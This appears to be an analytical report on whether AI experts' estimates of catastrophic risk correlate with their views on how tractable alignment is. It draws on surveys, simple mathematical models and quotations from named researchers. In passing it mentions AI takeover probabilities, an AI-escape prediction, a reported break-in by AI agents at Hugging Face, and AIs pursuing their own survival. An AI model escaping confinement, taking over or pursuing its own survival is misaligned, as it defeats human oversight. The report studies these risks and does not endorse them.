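# Whether experts' beliefs about the severity of AI risk and the tractability of alignment are correlated

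## What the two estimates are and what it means for them to be correlated

Some AI researchers think advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, and others put the chance close to zero. They also disagree about whether anyone can do much to prevent one. Part of this disagreement is about alignment, the task of getting AI systems to reliably pursue what their developers or humanity intend, and part is about politics, including laws, treaties and an agreed slowdown. A severity estimate is a person's view of how likely, and how bad, an AI-caused catastrophe is. A tractability estimate is a person's view of how much a given amount of extra effort would reduce the risk. The two are correlated if experts who give higher severity estimates also tend to give higher (or lower) tractability estimates. This depends only on what the experts believe, whether or not they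 are right about AI.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks both that the danger is large and that work could remove most of it. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and at 7% if governments cooperate closely enough to give safety researchers about ten years. Greenblatt has since estimated a smaller drop. Only politics could secure the ten years, but their purpose is to allow time for research. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Greenblatt as saying that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

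Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, agrees about the danger but rejects the remedy. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he compared a controllable superintelligence (an AI more capable than all humans combined) to a perpetual motion machine, and mocked experts who promise to work out how to control one if they get more grant money and a smarter team. In his view, the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence.

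A survey with questions only about the size of the risk could group Greenblatt and Yampolskiy together, yet their views have different implications for how people should use their money and careers. If Greenblatt is right, a donor should pay for safety research and for political work that gives researchers more time, and a young engineer has good reason to join the field. If Yampolskiy is right, the research can at best delay disaster, and the donor should back a permanent ban.

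### Who counts as an expert

This literature loosely defines an expert as anyone who builds AI systems for a living or studies them or their risks. That work doesn't make a person good at forecasting, and the group is varied. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with at least a year of postgraduate work in machine learning, or an accepted paper, and got 111 responses. Most came from academics, and about one in eleven came from AI safety researchers, mainly people from a single fellowship programme.

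Field asked respondents how much they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry staff 3.57. Because this gap is so wide, the mix of professions in a sample can change the result substantially, and the safety group was very small.

### What a severity estimate measures

The usual shorthand for a severity estimate is p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The term began as insiders' slang and reached a mass audience in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. People list these estimates side by side, even though they don't all measure the same thing. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a chart of such estimates, warns that they differ in what counts as doom, the period covered and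 the conditions assumed.

The definition of doom varies most visibly. Some people mean that everyone dies, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Disempowerment, the researchers' term for a future in which people survive but have no say in what happens, counts as doom only on the wider definition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) printed that figure next to the 10% to 20% that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gives for extinction. The two figures don't show which of them is more worried about extinction.

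The period an estimate covers matters as much. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. A risk of 10% per decade, if it held steady, would come to about 65% over a century. Many experts name no period, a problem that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists first among its reasons for not comparing the figures.

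Then there is the condition. Yampolskiy's famous figure, which different lists give as 99%, 99.9% or 99.99%, is a claim about what happens *if* somebody builds superintelligence. Yampolskiy told The Great Simplification that it simply expresses the impossibility of control, and that the separate nines mean nothing. Suppose a reader accepts the 99% but thinks governments have a nine-in-ten chance of preventing superintelligence for good. That reader's unconditional risk from superintelligence is about 10%, since 0.99 × 0.1 is 0.099. (Yampolskiy's own unconditional figure is presumably much higher, because he expects the labs to get there soon.)

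Some risk estimates are conditional on alignment effort, and these conditions complicate the search for a correlation most. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment", as quoted by Axios. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut an extinction estimate from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, and the lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. Estimates like these already include a view about what research will or won't achieve. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly calculates the total risk from steps that include the success of alignment.

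### Four things people mean by tractability

Tractability is the messier of the two words. People use it, or near-synonyms such as "solvable", for at least four questions:

- How hard is the technical problem of aligning very capable AI?
- How well do current safeguards work on current systems?
- How much would an extra unit of effort, say another hundred researchers, reduce the risk?
- Could governments or companies agree on laws, treaties or a slowdown, and would these help?

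Only the question about extra effort matches the definition of tractability given at the start. Technical tractability is the answer to that question for alignment research. Political tractability is the answer to the last question, and both parts of that question matter because a treaty that would work doesn't reduce risk if no one will sign it.

An expert can think current models are well behaved and still expect alignment to be hard. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* that simple interventions had made the company's 2025 models markedly better behaved. The evidence came from automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third scores the result. Leike called this alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce, and many of the same methods will no longer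 work the same way once they can't. Yampolskiy is less impressed even with current alignment, and took the 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as confirmation of a 2012 prediction that AI would escape confinement.

One person can rate alignment as tractable in one sense but not in another. Hubinger sounds optimistic about whether today's safeguards work, but not about how hard the remaining problem is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger judged most current language models "pretty well aligned", yet Hubinger also says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. We can't tell from either view how much Hubinger thinks another hundred researchers would help.

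Difficulty is also a poor guide to the value of extra effort because someone who thinks alignment is easy and someone who thinks it is impossible would give nearly the same answer to a question about the value of further research. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who formerly worked at Redwood Research, quit an AI safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work, telling Transformer that current strategies will be enough. Yampolskiy also sees no point in trying to solve alignment, because he thinks nothing will be enough.

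Experts divide differently again on the political question. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science and author of a leading AI textbook, thinks safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, describes its plan as "a recommendation, not a prediction". Its forecasters can think a slowdown would help a great deal and still doubt it will happen. Yampolskiy, though very pessimistic about alignment research, remarked that not building something is very easy.

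### What a correlation looks like

Two quantities correlate when knowing one helps you guess the other. The standard measure, *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the points on a graph of the two quantities lie on a rising straight line, at −1 they lie on a falling one, and at 0 there is no straight-line trend.

If experts' estimates of severity and tractability were unrelated, then in a group of 100 experts, about 25 of the 50 most worried about AI would also be in the half with the higher tractability estimates. At *r* = 0.5, about 33 would (assuming both sets of estimates follow a bell curve), which is a clear tendency with plenty of exceptions. At *r* = −0.25, about 21 would, and someone who knew all 100 experts might never notice the pattern.

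Field's survey provides a real example of a correlation of about that size. The more familiar respondents were with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field's conclusion describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong, but that overstates it for this concept. With roughly a hundred respondents, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.4 to just below zero. The correlation also doesn't show what causes what. Reading about AI safety may make people worry, or worried people may read more about it.

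### Across people, across topics, across possible worlds

A correlation is also measured across a set of things, and arguments about AI risk use three different sets. In the invented ratings below, on a scale from 1 to 10, two of these sets give correlations with opposite signs.

| | Misaligned AI: severity | Misaligned AI: tractability | AI-aided cyberattacks: severity | AI-aided cyberattacks: tractability |
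|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Expert B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Expert C | 4 | 7 | 2 | 6 |

In the table, the experts who are more worried about either topic are less hopeful about it, so the correlation across experts is negative. But every expert thinks misaligned AI is both more serious and more fixable than cyberattacks, so the correlation across research topics is positive. A study that averaged the experts' ratings for each topic would find only the positive correlation, which would not show that the more worried experts are more hopeful.

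The remaining kind of correlation is within one expert's beliefs, across the possible worlds they consider. Suppose an expert thinks alignment is equally likely to be fairly hard or extremely hard. If it is fairly hard, the risk is 20%, and doubling the research would reduce it to 10%. If it is extremely hard, the risk is 90%, and the same research would reduce it to 89%. Asked for single figures, this expert would report a risk of 55% and a reduction of 5.5 percentage points. Those figures don't show that nearly all of the benefit comes in the less dangerous case. A survey that collects one pair of numbers per person can't detect this kind of correlation.

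The correlation across people is useful to someone who suspects that experts believe what suits them, but a donor deciding what to fund would find it more useful to know how severity and tractability depend on each other across possible worlds.

### What stands in for a direct measurement

The most direct way to measure the correlation would be to ask a few hundred experts for their p(doom), clearly defined and by a specific date, and then ask the same people how much a stated amount of extra alignment work would lower it. No such study has turned up, but the literature is scattered across preprints and forum posts, so one may exist.

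Field's survey comes closest. Respondents who thought catastrophic risks were overstated also tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". This suggests a negative correlation between severity and tractability if tractability means how easy the problem is, for which the off-switch statement is a proxy. But someone who agrees with the statement may well think, like Garriga-Alonso, that more research would achieve little. The survey therefore doesn't show whether beliefs about severity correlate positively or negatively with beliefs about the value of extra effort.

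Other evidence also has gaps. In larger surveys, AI researchers answer questions about extinction and about the importance of safety research, which is different from its effectiveness. Surveys of safety specialists use more precise questions, but most of the respondents chose the field because they thought the work was worth doing. Forecasting tournaments produce carefully defined probabilities, but more often for the catastrophe than for the effect of efforts to prevent it. Public statements cover both judgements, but their wording varies. Psychologists have tested directly whether a general good or bad impression of a technology affects people's separate ratings of it, but mostly with members of the public and with technologies other than AI.

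## Why risk and tractability estimates are linked by logic and by selection

Even unbiased experts would probably give severity and tractability estimates that correlate, because the two estimates depend partly on the same assumptions and the people who answer surveys about AI risk aren't a random sample. A correlation alone is therefore not a sign of motivated reasoning. To interpret one, we need to know what correlation to expect from unbiased experts, and simple models give answers that range from strongly negative to strongly positive. The correlations in this section come from such models, not from surveys.

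### A p(doom) already includes a guess about alignment

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, from all causes, at one in six. He defines an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Unaligned AI was the largest contributor, at one in ten. In a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord explained that one in six allows for the efforts he expects people to make against these risks. If humanity kept mostly ignoring them, he would put the chance at about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought people would probably remove one but could remove both with a really serious effort.

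Ord gave that pair of figures for all risks together, but the same distinction applies to AI alone. Two experts might agree that AI has a one-in-three chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual, but one expects future alignment work to remove half of that risk and the other expects it to remove a tenth. The first would report a p(doom) of about 17% and the second 30%. A survey would record this as a disagreement about severity, although they disagree only about how much alignment work will reduce the risk.

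Estimates of all-in risk and tractability have a part-whole link: they are correlated because the risk estimate includes the expected effect of efforts to reduce it. If *B* is the business-as-usual risk and *s* is the share of it that an expert expects those efforts to remove, the all-in risk is *R* = *B*(1 − *s*). For a given *B*, experts with a higher *s* must report a lower *R*.

The choice of which numbers to compare can even reverse the sign of the correlation. If experts' values of *B* and *s* are independent and each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between *B* and *s* is zero. For the same experts and the same beliefs, the correlation between the all-in risk and *s* is −0.65, while the correlation between the business-as-usual risk (*B*) and the number of percentage points that efforts remove (*B* × *s*) is +0.65, because a larger risk leaves more to remove.

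The share *s* isn't quite tractability, because it depends on both how much effort an expert expects and how well each unit of effort works. Ord's optimism was partly about the amount of effort. He told Wiblin and colleagues that as AI and engineered pandemics come closer, near misses will probably alert people, and that if the risks are large, this "will become more obvious and people will react". On this view, greater danger brings a bigger response, so an expert with a high *B* would also expect a high *s*. Experts' all-in estimates would then differ less than their underlying views of the danger.

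Asking everyone for the business-as-usual risk would require defining it, which Ord found hard because "business as usual" could mean that effort stays at its present level or that it keeps growing on its present path. He preferred the all-in figure because that is what a probability normally means. Greenblatt partly avoids the problem by giving a separate risk estimate for each of several described levels of effort. This separates the size of the danger from the effect of the response, which a single p(doom) can't do.

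There are other reasons not to rely heavily on Ord's figures. *The Precipice* warns that each could easily be three times too high or too low. That margin is wider than the factor of two between one in six and one in three, though Ord may be surer of the ratio than of either number. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* also points out that the scope of "unaligned AI" is unclear. It might include AI that faithfully serves a power-hungry operator. Alignment research in the narrow sense would do little to prevent that, so a broader definition makes the risk look both larger and harder to reduce with such research.

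Watching one person's estimate change over time doesn't settle the matter either, because an estimate of risk can fall for two reasons. Ord describes both in the case of climate change. People have cut emissions below business-as-usual levels, which lowered the risk. Scientists have also narrowed the range for how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and so discovered that the risk was lower all along. Similarly, if an expert's p(doom) falls because labs worked harder on alignment, that is evidence that effort helps, but if it falls because alignment turned out to be easy, more effort may now be worth less.

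### The logistic success curve

The part-whole link concerns the effort an expert already expects, whereas tractability concerns extra effort. The usual starting point for thinking about extra effort is an S-shaped curve that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has used for many years. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor hopes to raise a badly led drone project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%. A security expert replies that the odds against success are more like 1,000,000 to 1, and that tactful advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would be five times as high but would still round to zero. A project with a 15% chance is on a steeper part of the curve, where the same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise its chance to 47%.

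Yudkowsky applied the picture to AI in 2022. He thought humanity's prospects were so poor that doubling the chance of survival would take it from 0% to 0%, and he proposed counting progress in the log odds of survival instead. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log odds are the logarithm of that.)

To see what the curve implies for the correlation, let *E* be the effort people make and *D* the difficulty of the problem, and let the risk be

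*R* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*E* − *D*)).

When effort equals difficulty, the risk is 50%. The odds of catastrophe, *R*/(1 − *R*), are *e*^(*D* − *E*), so each unit of effort divides the odds by *e*, about 2.7, wherever they start. The slope of the curve gives the effect on the risk itself:

d*R*/d*E* = −*e*^(*E* − *D*) / (1 + *e*^(*E* − *D*))² = −*R*(1 − *R*).

Extra effort therefore reduces risk at a rate of *R*(1 − *R*) per unit. The rate is 0.09 when the risk is 10%, 0.25 at 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and about 0.01 at 99%. These rates hold only for small additions of effort. A whole unit is large enough that the rate changes as it is added, so the next table shows the effect of a tenth of a unit.

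| Risk before the extra effort | Percentage points removed | Share of the risk removed | Proportional rise in the chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 9% | 1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 0.1% | 10% |

Each column is a reasonable reading of "how much would more effort help?" If experts answer with the share of the risk removed, which is proportional to 1 − *R*, severity and tractability have a perfect negative correlation. If they answer with the proportional increase in the chance of a good outcome, the correlation is almost perfectly positive. If they answer in log odds, the effort has the same effect at every level of risk, so tractability doesn't vary and can't correlate with severity.

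Percentage points removed are the most awkward measure, because they rise and then fall as *R* increases. If experts' risk estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the correlation between *R* and the points removed is exactly zero, even though *R* completely determines the points removed. The correlation is +0.97 among experts below 50% and −0.97 among those above 50%. A survey of mostly unworried researchers and a survey of very worried ones could therefore find correlations of opposite sign, even if everyone in both believed in the same curve relating *R* to the points removed.

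### When the curve is not enough

People with the same p(doom) can also have very different beliefs about how settled the outcome already is. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term future, illustrates this with a bill before a city council. You might give the bill even odds because the members are undecided, or because they will all follow the mayor, who has already made a decision you don't know. Lobbying the members looks much more useful in the first case.

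The essay uses the same logistic curve to show that the expected gain from a little effort is proportional to *p̄*(1 − *p̄*) minus the variance of *p*. Here *p* is the underlying chance of success, *p̄* is the expert's average estimate of it, and the variance measures the spread of the expert's guesses around *p̄*. For an expert who is sure that AI carries a 50% risk, the result is 0.25. An expert who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99% also reports 50%, but the result is 0.25 − 0.24, or about 0.01. More effort therefore looks about 25 times as valuable to the first expert.

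That is an extreme case. Forethought applied the formula to the chance that a surviving civilisation achieves a mostly great future, which the essay treats as highly uncertain, and found an uncertainty penalty of about 60%. The penalty was smaller for the chance of survival, which is closer to what p(doom) measures. Differences of this size would weaken a correlation between experts but probably wouldn't eliminate it.

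The bigger assumption is that a unit of effort changes the log odds by the same amount for every expert. Forethought represents the effectiveness of effort as α and acknowledges that it varies enormously between problems. With α included, a unit of effort reduces absolute risk by α*R*(1 − *R*), which is a fraction α(1 − *R*) of the existing risk. Experts surely disagree about α too. One may expect interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside AI models) to produce a breakthrough, while another with the same p(doom) expects it to fail.

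If opinions about α are unrelated to opinions about difficulty, they add noise. When risk estimates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the standard deviation of α equals its average, the correlation between the risk and the share of it removed weakens from −1 to −0.45. The correlation between the risk and the number of percentage points removed stays at zero.

The sign would reverse only if the more worried experts also thought effort was much more effective. The factor 1 − *R* falls from 0.5 at a risk of 50% to 0.1 at a risk of 90%. An expert at 90% would expect a unit of effort to remove a larger share of the risk than an expert at 50% would only if they thought it moved the log odds more than five times as far.

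### If the risk is high because few people have tried

Some problems are dangerous mainly because people have neglected them, and early progress on a neglected problem tends to take little effort. Someone who first becomes interested in AI risk because hardly anyone is working on it may therefore reasonably conclude both that the danger is high and that another researcher would help a lot.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a simple version of this argument. Suppose people will solve a problem once the resources they put into it reach a threshold, but nobody knows the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. If you spread your belief evenly over the orders of magnitude, each doubling of resources has the same chance of solving the problem. The chance that one extra unit solves it is then inversely proportional to the amount already planned.

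In an example with invented numbers, everyone agrees that solving alignment will take between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years and that failing to solve it in time means catastrophe. Experts disagree only about how much work people will do before the deadline. An expert who expects 10 researcher-years puts the risk at 75%, one who expects 100 puts it at 50%, and one who expects 1,000 puts it at 25%. One more researcher-year reduces the risk by about 1.1 percentage points for the most worried expert, 0.11 for the middle one and 0.011 for the least worried. Risk and tractability are therefore positively correlated, whether tractability is measured in percentage points or as the share of the risk removed.

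In the same model, the correlation turns negative if the experts agree that people will do 100 researcher-years of work but disagree about how difficult alignment is. An expert who thinks alignment could take up to 1,000 researcher-years puts the risk at 33%, and one who thinks it could take up to a million puts it at 67%. An extra researcher-year would reduce the risk by 0.14 percentage points by the first expert's estimate, but by only 0.07 by the second's.

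So the sign of the correlation depends on why experts disagree about the risk. Disagreement about how much work people will do raises the correlation, while disagreement about how hard the problem is lowers it. The logistic curve above can't show this because it depends only on the gap between effort and difficulty, so too little effort has the same effect as too much difficulty. The neglect argument also assumes diminishing returns, meaning that the thousandth researcher adds less than the tenth.

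It also depends on experts thinking in fixed amounts of effort, such as another hundred researchers. Many people who compare causes define tractability differently, as the share of the remaining problem that a given *percentage* increase in effort would solve. Forethought shows how this definition excludes neglect, which they count separately. In the example where experts disagree about how much work people will do, 1% more work lowers the risk by about 0.11 percentage points for all three experts. That is a smaller share of a 75% risk than of a 25% risk, so the correlation becomes negative again.

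It is debatable how well alignment fits the assumption of diminishing returns. In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields of research tend to benefit equally from each doubling of resources if they contain many separate problems, the difficulties of those problems range over several orders of magnitude, and no single discovery matters far more than the rest. The pattern can break down near the beginning or end of a field. Alignment might also have one hard central problem whose solution matters more than everything else, in which case evidence from ordinary fields would be of limited help. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives another exception, a problem that no one has a feasible plan to solve. For someone who believes alignment is such a problem, as Yampolskiy does, its neglect is no reason for hope.

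### Who ends up in the sample

The links above all arise from people's reasoning, but a correlation can also appear in a sample when the two beliefs are unrelated in the wider population. For example, a university might admit students who are good at either academic work or sport. As *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* explains, the two abilities will be negatively correlated among the students even if they are unrelated among applicants, because applicants who are weak at both don't get in. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue against the common assumption that an unrepresentative sample distorts averages but leaves associations more or less intact.

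People probably join AI safety in a similar way. They do so if the problem seems serious enough and their work seems likely enough to help. The less worried someone is about AI, the more promising the work must look for them to join. Among those who do join, the less worried therefore tend to be more hopeful about the work.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate under an idealised rule:

1. Score everyone's severity estimate, *X*, and tractability estimate, *Y*, so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Assume that both follow a bell curve and are independent.
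2. Add the scores to get *S* = *X* + *Y*, and subtract them to get *T* = *X* − *Y*. Both have a variance of 2, and for bell curves they are independent of each other.
3. Let people join the field when *S* is above some bar. This narrows the spread of *S* among those who join but doesn't affect *T*. If *v* is the fraction of the variance of *S* that remains, the variances are now 2*v* and 2.
4. Since *X* = (*S* + *T*)/2 and *Y* = (*S* − *T*)/2, the covariance of *X* and *Y* (a measure of how far they move together) is a quarter of the difference between those variances, or (*v* − 1)/2. The variance of each is a quarter of their sum, or (*v* + 1)/2.
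5. Divide one by the other to get the correlation, *r* = (*v* − 1)/(*v* + 1).

The false correlation gets stronger as the field becomes more selective. If the top half of people join, *v* is 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, which gives *r* = −0.47. If only the top tenth join, the bar is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the people above it are on average 1.755 standard deviations above. The standard formula for a bell curve with its lower part cut off then gives *v* = 1 + 1.28 × 1.755 − 1.755², or about 0.17, and *r* = −0.71.

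People also take jobs because of salaries, friends, visas and luck. If these factors influence the decision as much as the two beliefs combined, the correlations shrink to −0.19 and −0.26. Correlations of this size are still enough to hide or reverse a modest positive correlation in the population. Under the strict rule with the top half joining, a true correlation of +0.3 would appear as about −0.19 among members of the field.

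The effect of selection also depends on the rule for joining. If people had to pass a separate threshold for each belief, with neither making up for the other, two independent beliefs would stay independent among those who joined. Selection continues after people join. Each departure like Garriga-Alonso's removes someone who sees little danger and little use in further research. Yampolskiy, who has stayed, fits the trade-off because he is so worried about the risk.

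Surveying a broader group doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the top tenth become safety specialists under the strict rule. Among the other nine-tenths, the correlation is −0.17. A sample with both groups in their true proportions would correctly show no correlation, because the two beliefs are unrelated in this imaginary population. But a researcher who recruited equal numbers of specialists and outsiders to compare them would find a correlation of about +0.16 in the combined sample, because the specialists score higher on both beliefs.

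The signs that the different mechanisms predict are as follows.

| Mechanism | What the researcher compares, or whom | Predicted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Part-whole link | All-in risk and the share of risk that expected efforts remove | Negative |
| Part-whole link | Business-as-usual risk and the percentage points that expected efforts remove | Positive |
| Success curve | Risk and the share that extra effort removes | Negative |
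| Success curve | Risk and the percentage points that extra effort removes | Positive below 50%, negative above, near zero over the full range |
| Effectiveness that varies independently of difficulty | Risk and the share that extra effort removes | Negative but weaker |
| Neglect with diminishing returns | Risk and the effect of a fixed amount of extra effort, when experts disagree mainly about how much work people will do | Positive |
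| Selection into the field | Safety specialists only | Negative |
| Selection into the field | Specialists and outsiders, with specialists heavily over-represented | Can be positive |

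## Surveys of AI researchers in general

Most people who publish AI research don't work on safety, so surveying them largely avoids the selection effect that can produce a spurious negative correlation among specialists. These surveys asked how hard alignment is, how valuable it is to work on, whether people could switch off a badly behaved AI, and whether AI progress should slow down, but none asked how much extra effort would reduce the risk. The correlation looks different depending on which question stands in for tractability. The largest suitable dataset is public, but nobody seems to have calculated the correlation from it.

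### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The best-known surveys are those Katja Grace led at the research organisation AI Impacts in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports the 2022 and 2023 results and compares them with those from 2016. The 2022 survey had 738 respondents, all authors from two leading machine learning conferences. The 2023 survey went to about 20,000 people who had published in any of six conferences and journals in 2022, and 2,778 responded.

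Nearly everyone answered the main question about severity. Respondents had to assume that machines will at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, the median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%.

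These estimates are conditional on such machines existing, even for respondents who think they are impossible. They have no time limit and already reflect whatever each respondent expects alignment research to achieve.

Each person also answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5% for the version about future AI advances in general, 5% for the version limited to the next 100 years, and 10% for the version about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". These medians make little sense as a set of probabilities, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the mention of losing control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. If a change of wording can double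 the median, each answer is only a rough measure of what that person believes, which makes correlations look weaker than they are.

### Important and hard, but no more valuable to work on

To measure views on alignment, Grace and colleagues gave some respondents a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that a highly advanced AI would follow its instructions to the letter, even when the result wasn't what people had in mind. They then asked whether this was an important problem, and how hard it was and how valuable it was to work on today compared with other problems in AI.

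In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder or much harder than other problems. But respondents did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than working on something else.

The question about value comes closest to tractability. Respondents may have thought the problem mattered but doubted that work on it would get far. But the question asked about the value of working on it "today". In the same survey's combined forecast, high-level machine intelligence had an even chance of being feasible by 2047, and a researcher who expected it that late could have thought alignment solvable but not yet urgent. Respondents may also have thought that other problems in AI were just as important.

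The totals also don't show whether the people who called the problem important were the same people who called it hard. If the two judgements were unrelated, about 31% of respondents would have given both answers. But the published percentages are consistent with any overlap from 11% to 54%, and so with any correlation between the two answers from −0.80 to +0.94.

Respondents also said how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. The answers changed considerably between 2016 and 2023, while the typical severity estimate did not.

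| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share who wanted more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, respondents' mean estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome even fell, from 14% to 9%, while support for safety research held steady. Support for safety research therefore depends on more than how dangerous people think AI is. Perhaps respondents came to see the research as more likely to succeed, or as more respectable. Medians also change slowly when many people answer in round numbers, so some opinions may have changed even though the medians in the top row did not.

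### A correlation that anyone could calculate

Grace and colleagues have put the anonymised answers in a public repository, and in December 2024 AI Impacts released code for reanalysing the 2023 survey. Someone could therefore check whether respondents who gave a higher chance of catastrophe also rated alignment as harder, or as more valuable to work on. We found no published result of this kind. The closest finding is that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes.

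The survey's design does little to prevent an analyst from measuring the correlation. To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. But nearly everyone answered the question about extremely bad outcomes, so an analyst could include almost anyone who also answered a question about alignment. Random assignment makes that group smaller but no less representative. The question about prioritising safety research, for instance, had 1,329 answers in 2023, enough to measure a correlation to within about 0.05 either way. Even a question put to 5% of respondents would have about 140 answers and a margin of about 0.17.

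Giving each question to only some respondents is a bigger problem for the extinction questions. Only 661 people saw the version about losing control of AI, and about half of them would also have seen any given question that went to half the sample. That leaves about 330 people, for a margin of error of about 0.11 on the correlation. The estimate would still be far more precise than any direct evidence available now.

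Interpreting the correlation would be harder. People who expect a catastrophe have a reason to call work on the problem valuable, even if they think each researcher would achieve little. Ratings of severity and value would then be positively correlated whatever people believed about tractability. An analyst could partly correct for this by comparing only respondents who rated the problem as equally important. If the more worried people in such a group rated the work as less valuable, that would suggest they thought the problem was less tractable, though they might instead think that plenty of other people were already working on it.

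The 2024 survey could provide newer data, but its results don't seem to be out. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied in July 2025 that they should be out soon, and was still promising them in October. The published answers therefore predate the rapid progress of the past three years, and many respondents may since have changed their minds about both how severe the risk is and how tractable alignment is.

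### Objections to the AI Impacts surveys

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that many of the questions take the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking for probabilities treats AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also note that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

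Grace's reply, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, mostly addresses the suspicion that worried researchers were keener to take part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid respondents $50. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit when they saw the questions about extinction. About 10% said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them. Grace also found that respondents who had given those impacts little or very little thought gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

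This is a good defence of the median, but not directly of a correlation, which selection can distort without changing the median. But selection would create a false correlation only if people's decisions to take part depended on both beliefs, and that seems unlikely on a large scale when the invitation revealed so little. The AI Impacts data are therefore a better place to look for the correlation than a survey of people who chose to work on safety.

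The reply is less complete on framing. AI Impacts varied the wording so that readers could see how much it mattered, and half of the respondents answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any about extinction. Neither step addresses the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Grace also concedes that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" people had in mind, and some respondents wrote in dangers other than extinction. This matters for tractability too, since alignment research would do little about some of those dangers, such as a dictator with obedient AI systems.

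### Beliefs that go together

Of the researchers covered here, only Field has published correlations between individual experts' beliefs about the danger of AI and their beliefs about controlling it. Field went through 42 interviews with AI experts, used Anthropic's Claude to extract the main objections to AI safety, and turned the most common into nine statements. Respondents rated their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Six of the statements are relevant to this report's question.

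| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers (average) | Academics (average) | Industry (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
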